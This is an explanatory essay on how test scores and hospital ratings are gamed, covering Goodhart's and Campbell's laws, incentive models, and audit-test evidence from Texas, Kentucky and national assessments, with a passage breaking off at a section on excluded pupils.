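# How test scores and report cards are gamed: the evidence from schools and hospitals, and its bearing on AI

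## What is gaming, and why would judging people by a number make the number misleading?

A geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, wanted a better performance rating, so she gave her ninth-grade classes answers to questions from the state's tests of basic skills. The case came to light in 1989, and the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) cite it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* as an example of how testing can distort teaching.

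*Gaming* is any response that raises a measure of performance without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure. It can arise wherever jobs, diplomas or reputations depend on a number. Much of the evidence comes from schools and hospitals, because both keep detailed records that researchers can check later.

The *measure*, or proxy, is the number that people record and act on, such as a school's pass rate or a surgeon's death rate. The *underlying quality* is what the measure is supposed to track, such as learning or good care. It is usually harder to observe than the measure, which is why people use a measure. The *stakes* are the rewards and penalties that depend on the number, such as a teacher's bonus, a pupil's diploma or a hospital's standing with its patients.

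*Manipulation* is gaming that alters the recorded score itself, as when graders raised failing marks to passing ones on the Regents examinations, New York State's high-school tests. *Selection* changes who sits the test, who gets treatment or who counts in the figures. Critics feared selection when New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart surgery, because surgeons can lower their death rates by turning away the sickest patients. The Greenville teacher changed no scores and excluded no pupils, but her pupils' correct answers no longer showed that they knew the material. Gaming a test in any of these ways produces *score inflation*, the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect more learning of the subject.

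Gaming doesn't have to be dishonest. A teacher who drills a class on the question types that turn up every year breaks no rule, and may be following the principal's orders. But if the drill raises marks by ten points and only two of those reflect greater knowledge of the subject, the other eight are inflation.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s, one while thinking about monetary policy and the other about how to evaluate social programs.

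The first was Charles Goodhart, a British economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the growth of some measure of the money supply, expecting this to control inflation. Each country chose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have weakened them anyway. But the breakdown looked worst for the measures that governments had picked as targets.

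At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He writes that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", and he had only limited observation to support it. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns regularities that are statistically genuine but depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from. Regularities in banking can collapse because, when a government restrains one kind of deposit, banks can offer another kind that falls outside the definition. McIntyre (2000) quotes a 1990 reference book as saying that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets".

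A closely related idea in economics, the Lucas critique, is that people change their behavior when policy changes, so patterns from the old policy are a poor guide to the new one. Goodhart thinks his own law is somewhat broader, because it also covers the people who set the target. Officials who have announced a target want to claim success, so they may change their own conduct to reach it, or ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. The second possibility matters a good deal in education, where the authority that should catch inflated scores may also take credit for them.

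Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose article *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the spread of audit in British universities. McIntyre says Strathern, following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin, restated the law "more succinctly and more generally".

Strathern's restatement makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's original. Goodhart said that a relationship between two quantities tends to fail under pressure. Strathern's version is about the worth of the measure itself, and it doesn't allow for a partial loss. Taken literally, it implies that patients would learn nothing from a surgical death rate once a state published it, a claim that has to be tested against evidence.

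Neither wording covers what happens to the underlying quality. A score can lose its value as evidence whether pupils learn more than before or less. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that whether either version holds depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often very large gaps occur (the distribution's tail). Harm is more likely when the tail is long.

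The second law comes from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating social programs. Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that Campbell's law arguably came first. Campbell wrote that the more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt" the activities it is meant to monitor. He counted these as two laws, one about the number becoming misleading and the other about damage to the work it measures, which Goodhart's remark leaves out.

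Campbell's example from policing shows the difference between spoiling a statistic and harming the work it is meant to measure. Some cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which spoils the statistic but may do little other harm. The same pressure also damaged justice through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell relied on believed that many of these confessions were false.

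Campbell saw a very clear case of this in schools. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and the contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. They taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, the contractors replied that they had achieved the agreed goal of raising scores on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the goal of the teaching.

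Campbell also compared two counts in Chicago, anticipating a method education researchers now rely on. People there distrusted the vote count, despite its elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right. Jobs and money had always depended on votes, but until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything, so nobody had a reason to corrupt it.

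### How rewards redirect effort

Around 1990, economists supplied a mechanism for Campbell's second law. Their older models of performance pay gave the worker, or *agent*, a single task. The main drawback of strong incentives in those models is risk, because results depend partly on luck and a cautious worker wants extra pay for bearing that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, some easy for the employer to measure and some impossible. Pay then also affects how the agent divides attention among the tasks. Their main example was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills in favor of the narrow basics on the test.

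An example with invented numbers shows what the opponents meant. A teacher has 10 hours. Each hour of ordinary teaching adds 2 points to the class's test score and 2 units to its learning. Each hour of coaching for the test adds 3 points to the score and nothing to learning.

| Hours of teaching | Hours of coaching | Score | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

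If the teacher moves four hours to coaching, the score rises from 20 to 24 and learning falls from 20 to 12. An official who sees only the score reports a 20% gain in a year when the children learned 40% less. The reward also gives the teacher no reason to stop at four hours, since each further hour she moves adds another point to the score. If she does stop, it is because she cares about the children, fears a complaint or likes teaching.

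In the extreme case, Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract is a fixed salary, even where a perfectly reliable test of basic skills exists. Suppose that an hour on either task tires the teacher equally. She will then spend her time on whichever task pays more for the next hour, and will do both only if they pay the same. Her employer can't pay for a task that can't be measured, so to keep her working on both, it must pay no bonus for the measured task either. This assumes that teachers will do some work willingly without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. Where they do very little unless paid by results, the argument for a fixed salary fails.

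Between the extremes, the authors derive a formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and B₂ the value of a little more teaching of higher-order thinking, which no test captures. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome effort on one task makes further effort on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the amount of noise in the test. For a teacher who does not mind risk, the denominator is 1, so the best rate equals the numerator. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1, that rate is 0.5 when the two kinds of teaching compete, with C₁₂ at 0.5, and 1.5 when they help each other, with C₁₂ at −0.5. In the second case the employer should reward test scores more heavily than the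 basic skills alone would justify. Whether to pay teachers by test scores therefore depends partly on C₁₂, which is an empirical fact about classrooms.

Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to studies of electronics firms, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent agents on commission in others. Difficulty in measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own employees. But this finding is about how firms arrange work, and it does not show that a bonus for test scores lowers learning.

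In a model the economist George Baker published in 1992, a measure is useful for incentives only so far as the actions that raise it also raise quality. It is not enough that the measure has gone up and down with quality in the past. Children who read a great deal have large vocabularies, so a vocabulary test may sort strong readers from weak ones very well. But a teacher can also raise scores by drilling a list of likely words, which doesn't turn children into readers. The test is useful as a basis for pay only so far as the teacher's best way of raising scores is to get children reading. This is another form of Goodhart's point about regularities, since the old correlation came from a time when nobody was drilling the list.

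Incentives can still do more good than harm, and a second model makes the trade-off exact. An agent chooses an amount of real teaching, t, and an amount of gaming, g. The score is t + g, but the value to society is t alone. The agent's effort costs (t² + g²)/2, so each activity becomes more tiresome the more of it the agent does. Pay is b times the score, where b is the strength of the stakes. One more unit of either activity earns the agent b, while the next unit of teaching costs t and the next unit of gaming costs g, so the agent increases each until t = g = b. Value is then b, and total cost is (b² + b²)/2 = b². Pay only moves money between the parties, so the surplus is b − b².

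| Stakes (b) | Score | Value (real teaching) | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The surplus is greatest at b = 1/2 and falls to zero at b = 1, even though real teaching rises with b throughout the table. At b = 1, the teaching is worth 1, but it costs the agent 1/2, and the effort wasted on gaming costs the other 1/2. If gaming were impossible, b = 1 would be the best choice, with a surplus of 1/2. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise note in a footnote that if an agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the best incentive weighs that loss against the real work it encourages.

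The teacher with ten hours can coach only by teaching less, whereas in the second model gaming is tiring but takes nothing away from teaching. Quality in that model therefore rises with the stakes, even though half of every score is false. Real schools and hospitals could resemble either example, so evidence of gaming does not prove that quality fell. Even if quality rose, the stakes may not have been worth having.

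Goodhart himself took up this kind of model nearly half a century after Sydney. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers people who face a prediction formula and can change the facts about themselves that go into it. If the effort or money this takes grows with the square of the change, the error in the prediction is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the formula. This is because people shift each fact in proportion to its weight, and the formula then multiplies the shift by that weight again. In suitable units, one fact with a weight of 1 produces an error of 1, while two facts with weights of 1/2 produce 1/4 each, or 1/2 together. On these assumptions, gaming distorts a rating based on a single number more than one that divides the same total weight among several.

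### Four ways a proxy fails

Gaming is one of four reasons Manheim and Garrabrant give for why a measure can fail to reflect the quality behind it. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but cannot observe it, and so accepts only cases whose score on some metric passes a threshold.

In the *regressional* case, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones. Suppose that half the variation in average test scores among a state's schools is chance. The best estimate for a school that scores 10 points above average is then that its quality is only 5 points above average, and the state's top ten schools will, as a group, score lower the next year even if their quality stays the same. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of picking basketball players on height alone. It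 treats this as the easiest of the four failures to correct, because one can discount high scores in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because discounting corrects the estimate but the schools on the list are still partly there by luck. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that this is only leftover error and irrelevant to Goodhart's law. The objection is sound for the study of gaming, since no one has changed their behavior in response to the metric. The effect still matters because observers can easily mistake it for gaming or improvement.

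*Extremal* failure occurs when pressure pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary hospitals, shorter stays after an operation may go with smoother recoveries. But a hospital that keeps cutting stays will eventually send home people who are still ill, and it could not easily have predicted that point from ordinary hospitals' data. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to foresee than regressional failure, because the system's behavior changes sharply as it scales up.

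The *causal* kind arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a pair of tests on which the same students tend to do well, partly because of a general skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill in everybody, scores on both tests may rise, but the two scores will agree less, and each will be a poorer guide to the rest of what the students know. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the students need not be worse off.

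*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. A surgeon who wants a low published death rate can decline the patients most likely to die. The state wanted better surgery but instead gave the surgeon a reason to avoid risk. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law as adversarial, along with the "cobra effect", which is named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

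The boundary between the last two kinds depends on who is acting. If a teacher changes marks that only she uses to follow her class's progress, she has made a causal error and fooled herself. She is an adversary in the paper's sense if she makes the same changes because the state will judge her school by the result. Most gaming in schools and hospitals is adversarial, and it can work through any of the other three kinds, because an agent can exploit noise, push a measure to an extreme or break a causal link on purpose.

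### Difference-in-differences

Chance and general trends can produce changes that look like effects of the stakes. Campbell warned, for example, that a program that takes only the lowest scorers will show gains even if it does nothing, because some of those children just had a bad day at the first test. A simple before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence. Much of the research on gaming instead uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

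Suppose a state attaches penalties to its test, and the pass rate rises from 60 to 70 percent. In a neighboring state without penalties, it rises from 58 to 63 percent over the same years. The first state gained 10 points and the second 5, so the estimated effect of the penalties is 10 − 5 = 5 points. The states can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes that without the penalties the first state would also have gained 5 points. Researchers usually look at whether the two states' pass rates moved together in earlier years. If the first state introduced penalties because of one unusually bad year, part of its 10-point gain is an ordinary recovery, and the estimate will wrongly include that recovery in the effect of the penalties.

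## How much of a rise in high-stakes test scores is real learning?

A child who has learned to subtract should be able to do it on any reasonable test. Researchers therefore check the gains that schools report against an *audit test*, a low-stakes test of the same subject, to see how much of the gain also appears there. If a district's scores rise by 20 points on its official test and by 5 on an audit test with a comparable scale, 15 points of the gain are specific to the official test. Some or all of those 15 points are probably score inflation.

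The inference can be wrong if the audit test covers topics that the district teaches in a later grade, if pupils don't try hard on a test that doesn't count, or if different pupils took the two tests. Most disputes over this evidence are about whether researchers have ruled out such explanations.

### A district takes its old test again

In 1990 a large, poor city school district in the United States let researchers test its third-graders, on condition that they kept its name secret. The district gave its pupils a commercial multiple-choice test each spring and published each school's results. Until 1986 it used a test that *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) calls Test C. It then switched to another, Test B. Four years after the district last used Test C, the researchers gave it to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

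Scores on both tests are *grade equivalents*. A score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade, and each 0.1 is one academic month. The district tested its third graders in the spring, when the national median was 3.7.

| Median school, mathematics | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 (official) | 4.25 |
| Test B, 1987 (official) | 3.7 |
| Test B, 1990 (official) | 4.3 |
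| Test C, 1990 (audit) | 3.83 |
| Test C, 1990 (audit), on newer norms | 3.7 |

The district's official scores fell when it changed tests but had recovered by 1990. On Test C, however, its schools were about four months behind where they had been in 1986. Comparing Test C with Test B in 1990 requires a correction, because publishers set norms by testing a national sample, and Test C's norms were seven years older and easier to beat. With norms of about the same age, the median school scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

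The pupils of 1990 did not necessarily know less than those of 1986. The 1986 score was also an official result, so teachers had presumably been preparing their classes for Test C, which may have inflated that score too.

Some schools had far larger gaps than the median. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five schools did better on Test C, by about three months at most. Among roughly 750 pupils who took both tests, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally in mathematics on Test B and at the 51st on Test C.

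Pupils might have scored lower on Test C because it didn't count and they didn't try. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a *parallel form* of Test B, with different questions built to the same design, a few weeks after the official testing. This test didn't count either, so if low effort explained the gap, scores should have dropped here too. They stayed within one academic month of the official scores in reading, mathematics and vocabulary. The result also suggests that teachers had not just taught the answers to the official questions, since pupils did about as well on new ones. The pupils' gains carried over to another version of Test B, but much less to Test C.

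Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, is unconvinced. He notes that the researchers admitted they could not separate the effect of low effort, which would lower scores on the parallel form, from that of practice on the official test, which would raise them. The two effects could have cancelled out, though only if they were almost exactly equal in three subjects. Phelps also asks how the official test could have had high stakes if pupils tried no harder on it. But the published results put pressure on teachers and principals, and eight-year-olds may work about equally hard on any test an adult gives them.

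His better objection is that tests differ in content. One third-grade mathematics test may require knowledge of fractions while another does not, and a curriculum can change in four years. When Phelps compared the standards of four states, he found many topics in data and probability that only one or two of the states expected young children to learn. He sees no reason why scores on two independently written tests should agree.

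The 1991 study also included a test that the researchers wrote to match the content of Test B but in a different format, with open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Because such questions are harder, the researchers used pupils in two other districts to work out how scores on the two tests corresponded. One district had low-stakes testing, and the other had high-stakes testing but did not use Test B. After this conversion, pupils in the unnamed district scored seven months lower on the new test than on Test B in mathematics, and three months lower in reading. A difference in topics cannot easily explain that gap, because the new test was meant to cover the same topics as Test B.

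Reading scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, as in mathematics, but the evidence of inflation in reading was otherwise weaker. The median school in 1990 did about as well on Test C as on Test B, and scores on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Koretz and colleagues also considered whether the district's population had changed. Schools where minority enrollment grew tended to fall more on Test C, with a correlation of −0.31 in mathematics. But average minority enrollment had hardly changed, so it could not explain the general fall. A more serious limitation is that the results come from one grade in one district, and nobody can repeat the study because the district and both commercial tests remain anonymous.

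### The national assessment and the "Texas miracle"

Auditing score gains across whole states requires a test that every state gives and that schools have no reason to prepare for. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal program that Congress requires, nearly meets both conditions. It now tests fourth- and eighth-graders in reading and mathematics, normally every two years. In a typical state, about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools take each test. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the assessment can cover far more material than one child could get through.

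Very little depends on NAEP results. The test produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so nobody can use it to withhold a diploma or pay a bonus. Trained administrators, not classroom teachers, give the test. State officials may still care about their published averages. Pupils may also make less effort than on a test that counts, but Klein, Hamilton and colleagues argue in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) that their effort should be much the same from year to year. Low effort would then lower a state's scores without changing their trend.

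They studied the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), which high-school students had to pass to graduate. Its results also affected how teachers and principals were evaluated, and sometimes how much they were paid. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". The researchers measured gains on both tests as *effect sizes*, meaning the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread). For comparison, third-graders in small classes in Tennessee outscored those in large classes in reading by an effect size of about 0.25.

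Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS, the Texas state test, rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, the national test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, and most of that matched a rise across the country. The gains on the TAAS were two to three times as large as those on NAEP. In eighth-grade mathematics, TAAS scores rose sharply, but Texas improved only slightly more than the nation on NAEP.

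In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well ahead of the country. The TAAS gains were larger still, although they cover 1994 to 1998 because of the testing schedules. Some of the reported improvement in this subject was probably real, but the state test exaggerated it. The NAEP gains may also be a little too high, because Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities and holding more pupils back a grade.

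The gap between white and black pupils also moved in opposite directions on the two tests. In 1998 the average white fourth-grader in Texas was a full standard deviation ahead of the average black fourth-grader in reading on NAEP, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On the TAAS the gap had shrunk to about half that size. Some of the narrowing on the TAAS could be a ceiling effect, because pupils who already get nearly everything right have little room to improve. But a ceiling would also hold down the state's total gain, so it cannot explain why that gain was so large.

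Klein and colleagues had become curious about Texas because of odd results from 20 schools there, where about 2,000 fifth-graders took the TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests. Pupils who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on the other mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between the schools' averages on those two tests was 0.02, so a school's TAAS average was almost no help in predicting its average on the other. The schools' averages on the three other tests correlated strongly with one another, at between 0.71 and 0.88. One would expect this pattern if some schools coached much more than others, because coaching would raise a whole school's average while the abler pupils within each school would still score higher. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers declined to generalize from them.

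Kentucky also held its schools accountable through a state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject, the largest in reading and mathematics. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) then examined the scores themselves, and Klein and colleagues cite it among the studies that found inflation.

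Yet Kentucky's fourth-graders also improved in reading on NAEP between 1994 and 1998. To check whether the exclusion of weaker pupils from the 1998 test explained the gain, a researcher looked at how similar pupils had done on the state's own reading test. The researcher concluded that the gain was as large as first reported (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). So inflated scores on a state's test do not rule out real progress in the same state.

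### How predictable questions make coaching possible

No test can cover a whole subject, so every test samples from it. The sample is a fair guide to the rest only if teachers can't predict what will be in it.

Suppose a state expects pupils to master 30 skills, but the same ten supply three-quarters of the marks every year. A class starts out answering 60% of questions correctly on every skill, so its score is 60. The teacher then shifts time toward the ten heavily tested skills, and the class now gets 80% right on those and 45% on the other twenty. Its score rises to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 45, or about 71. But its average across all 30 skills falls from 60% to about 57%, as an audit test that weighted every skill equally would show.

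Jennings and Bearak (2014) studied questions from three states' tests and found that, year after year, a small number of skills accounted for a large share of the marks, while other skills were consistently left out. Pupils did better on questions on skills that had carried more weight in the past, which suggests that teachers had noticed the pattern.

The format of test questions can be as predictable as their content. Texas published its questions after each round of testing and wrote new ones for the next, but the new questions closely resembled the old ones in wording, graphics and topics. Some schools hired outside contractors to help raise their scores. If questions about area always show a rectangle with its sides labeled, a teacher can train pupils to multiply the two numbers. Those pupils may not know what to do when a question describes a room in words.

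Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared state test results with NAEP, a national low-stakes test, and found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. He then went through the Texas tests question by question. Differences in skills and question formats explain why fourth-graders' scores rose more on the TAAS, the state test, than on NAEP, but they do not explain the gap among eighth-graders, whose cause is still unresolved.

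Coaching could explain the fourth-grade finding, but so could good teaching of Texas's curriculum, which the TAAS was supposed to measure. Whether the extra gain counts as inflation depends on what people take the score to mean. Pupils who improved on the skills and question types that the TAAS favored did learn something, but a parent who read the results as progress in mathematics generally would have overestimated that progress.

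### The gap since 2009

State tests still show more progress than NAEP, but by a smaller margin than before. In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate that state trends exceeded NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years from 2009 to 2024. They cite two earlier estimates of about 0.08, one from 26 states in 2003–2005 and the other from Jacob's work on four states in the 1990s. Their own estimate compares 628 pairs of trends, using only periods in which a state kept its test and passing standards unchanged and leaving out 2019–2022 because of the pandemic.

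In those pairs, the average state test score rose by 0.060 standard deviations every two years while the NAEP score rose by 0.014, so less than a quarter of the apparent progress showed up on the audit test. In the pairs since 2015, state scores rose by an average of 0.041 while NAEP scores fell by 0.008. A gap of 0.05 is small over two years, but if a state kept the same test for a decade, it would add up to 0.25, as much as the advantage of small classes in Tennessee. The gap has also varied over time. It was essentially zero between 2011 and 2013, and 0.052 between 2022 and 2024.

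Reardon and colleagues also asked whether the states that improve most on their own tests also improve most on NAEP. After correcting for sampling noise in NAEP, they estimated a correlation of 0.47 for the period since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The true correlations may be higher, because state trends are noisier than they appear. Each year's state test has new questions, and officials can make small mistakes, called *linking error*, when they convert the results to the previous year's scale. When the researchers assumed the largest amount of linking error they tried, the correlation since 2015 rose from 0.61 to 0.87, but the average gap of 0.05 barely changed.

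A state test can therefore run too high and still be informative. A watch that is always five minutes fast is perfectly useful to anyone who knows about the five minutes. State tests are less regular than that, so subtracting 0.05 from every state's gain is not enough. One also has to discount unusually large gains, because much of what makes them unusual is specific to the state's test. The best estimate of a state's true change on NAEP takes this form:

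estimated NAEP change = average NAEP change + k × (state test change − average state test change)

The multiplier k is the covariance of the two changes divided by the variance of the state test changes, or about 0.22 for the years since 2015. If a state's own test shows a gain of 0.10, the estimate is −0.008 + 0.22 × (0.10 − 0.041), or about 0.005, which is practically no gain. For a state that reports a gain of 0.20, the estimate is about 0.03.

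The table gives the typical error of several ways of estimating a state's true change on NAEP since 2015.

| Method | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| State test gain, taken at face value | 0.087 |
| State test gain minus the average gap | 0.072 |
| The state's own NAEP result | 0.046 |
| The average NAEP change, used for every state | 0.032 |
| The formula above, using the state test | 0.025 |
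| State test and NAEP combined | 0.022 |

The formula is more accurate than a state's own NAEP result partly because NAEP tests a small sample, while nearly every pupil takes the state test, but mostly because of the discounting. Based on the researchers' estimate of the variance, true NAEP changes differ so little between states that guessing the average for every state is already more accurate than using each state's own NAEP result. Adding the state test results then reduces the error by about a fifth.

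The researchers do not attribute the gap to any cause. Coaching, cheating and the exclusion of weak pupils could all produce it. Teaching that follows the state's curriculum could also produce it, if the state's test matches that curriculum better than NAEP does. In that case, part of the 0.05 is real learning that NAEP does not measure.

### Stakes or lax security?

Phelps accepts that test scores can be badly inflated, but he blames lax security rather than high stakes. His main evidence comes from a scandal of the 1980s. In 1987 a West Virginia physician, John Jacob Cannell, reported that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town on American radio where "all the children are above average". Cannell suspected cheating, but the effect can also occur without it if the norms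 are old and pupils everywhere have improved since the publisher tested its national sample.

According to Phelps, all but one of the tests in Cannell's data had low stakes, because no law attached consequences to them. Schools often gave these tests themselves with little supervision. South Carolina kept the booklets for its graduation exam sealed until test day, but it let teachers look through the commercial test beforehand. On the commercial test, 64% of the state's fourth-graders scored at or above the national median.

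This is a good reason not to blame formal penalties alone. But poor security only gives people an opportunity to inflate scores, and they still need a reason to do it. Phelps also writes that the scores mattered a great deal to administrators, who could advertise the gains as evidence of their own performance. A reputation that depends on a number is enough of a stake for Campbell's law to apply, even if no statute mentions it.

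Phelps's statistics are inconclusive. He measured each state's score inflation as its margin above the national median on the commercial test minus its advantage on NAEP. In a regression on 20 states, those with a high-stakes test somewhere in their system had less inflation, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Tighter security had no detectable effect, and the estimate went slightly against his theory. He concedes that the data are a poor test of the theory, since states could choose which of their tests to describe when Cannell asked about security. The strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score. This is partly a result of how he measured inflation, because a state that did badly on NAEP by chance would appear to have inflated its commercial test scores.

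He also doubts that coaching raises scores much. In the research he reviews, commercial courses for the SAT, a college admission test, raise scores by about 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics, which he calls "virtually nothing". But both figures are larger than the two-year gap between state tests and NAEP, and schools can spend far more hours on preparation than a commercial course does.

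### Real gains under high stakes

Stakes can also raise learning, and NAEP scores are the natural place to look for evidence of this. The most careful evidence concerns No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that made every state test its pupils annually and hold schools accountable for the results. The law changed much less in states that already had such systems. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) compares how far NAEP scores departed from their earlier trend in those states and in the others. This method resembles difference-in-differences, but it allows the two groups to have been improving at different rates before the law. The paper finds that the law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores, but it finds no similar gain in reading.

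Earlier evidence was mixed. Education Next's *Evaluating NCLB* describes a University of California analysis which concluded that fourth-graders' progress on NAEP had slowed since the law. Progress might have slowed even more without the law, so the slowdown does not show that the law did harm. A comparison between states is meant to deal with that problem. Phelps cites the economist John Bishop, who found that students in places with high-stakes graduation exams did better on low-stakes tests taken years before the exam, after controlling for other factors.

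The evidence from state policies of the 1990s is similar but less certain. Braun (2004), in *Reconsidering the Impact of High-stakes Testing*, compared 15 states that attached severe consequences to test results with 18 other states. Between 1992 and 2000, the high-stakes states gained about four points more on NAEP mathematics in both fourth and eighth grade, on a scale that runs to 500. Some of them had also begun to exclude more pupils from the test. North Carolina, which gained the most, raised its fourth-grade exclusion rate by more than nine percentage points. Braun concluded that exclusions could not account for the overall difference, but he warned against concluding that high stakes had caused it, since these states were carrying out other reforms at the same time.

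The high-stakes states' advantage disappeared when Braun followed the same generation of pupils from fourth grade to eighth. On that measure, the low-stakes states did slightly better. The two findings are compatible. If high-stakes states taught more mathematics by fourth grade and their pupils kept that lead, scores would rise in both grades from one generation to the next, but no generation would gain more than usual between fourth grade and eighth.

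## How do schools raise their ratings by choosing whom to teach and whom to test?

A school can raise its rating by giving extra teaching to the few pupils whose results are most likely to change the rating, or by keeping its weakest pupils' scores out of the figures. Neither method involves coaching a whole class for the test or altering answer sheets.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Many accountability systems judge a school by the share of its pupils who reach a *cutoff*, the score at which the consequences change. Here the cutoff is the pass mark. Suppose it is 60, and Ana is on course to score 30, Ben 55 and Carla 85. Their teacher has ten spare hours for tutoring. Each hour of tutoring would add two points to Ana's score, because she has the most basic material to catch up on, and one point to Ben's or Carla's.

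| Who gets the ten hours | Ana | Ben | Carla | Points gained | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 55 | 85 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Ana | 50 | 55 | 85 | 20 | 1 of 3 |
| Ben | 30 | 65 | 85 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| Carla | 30 | 55 | 95 | 10 | 1 of 3 |

Ana would learn the most from the tutoring, but only tutoring Ben raises the pass rate. The teacher would do best to tutor Ana if the state moved the pass mark to 45, or Carla if the state moved it to 90. If the state judged the school by its average score instead, the teacher would do best to tutor Ana regardless of the pass mark.

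Ben learns something, so tutoring him is not gaming in the way that giving him the answers would be. But the pass rate doubles while the class learns half as much as it could have.

Chicago's schools seem to have responded in this way. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied two reforms there: the No Child Left Behind law in 2002 and a similar program the district introduced in 1996. They compared pupils who took the tests under each reform with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, who would probably have improved too if teaching had become better for everyone.

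The passing standard was harder in some grades and years than in others. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded from the pattern of gains that teachers had shifted their attention toward pupils near whichever standard applied. They inferred this from scores and did not observe lessons. The scores also came from high-stakes tests, so coaching may have inflated some of the gains among pupils in the middle.

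### Pupils whose scores don't count

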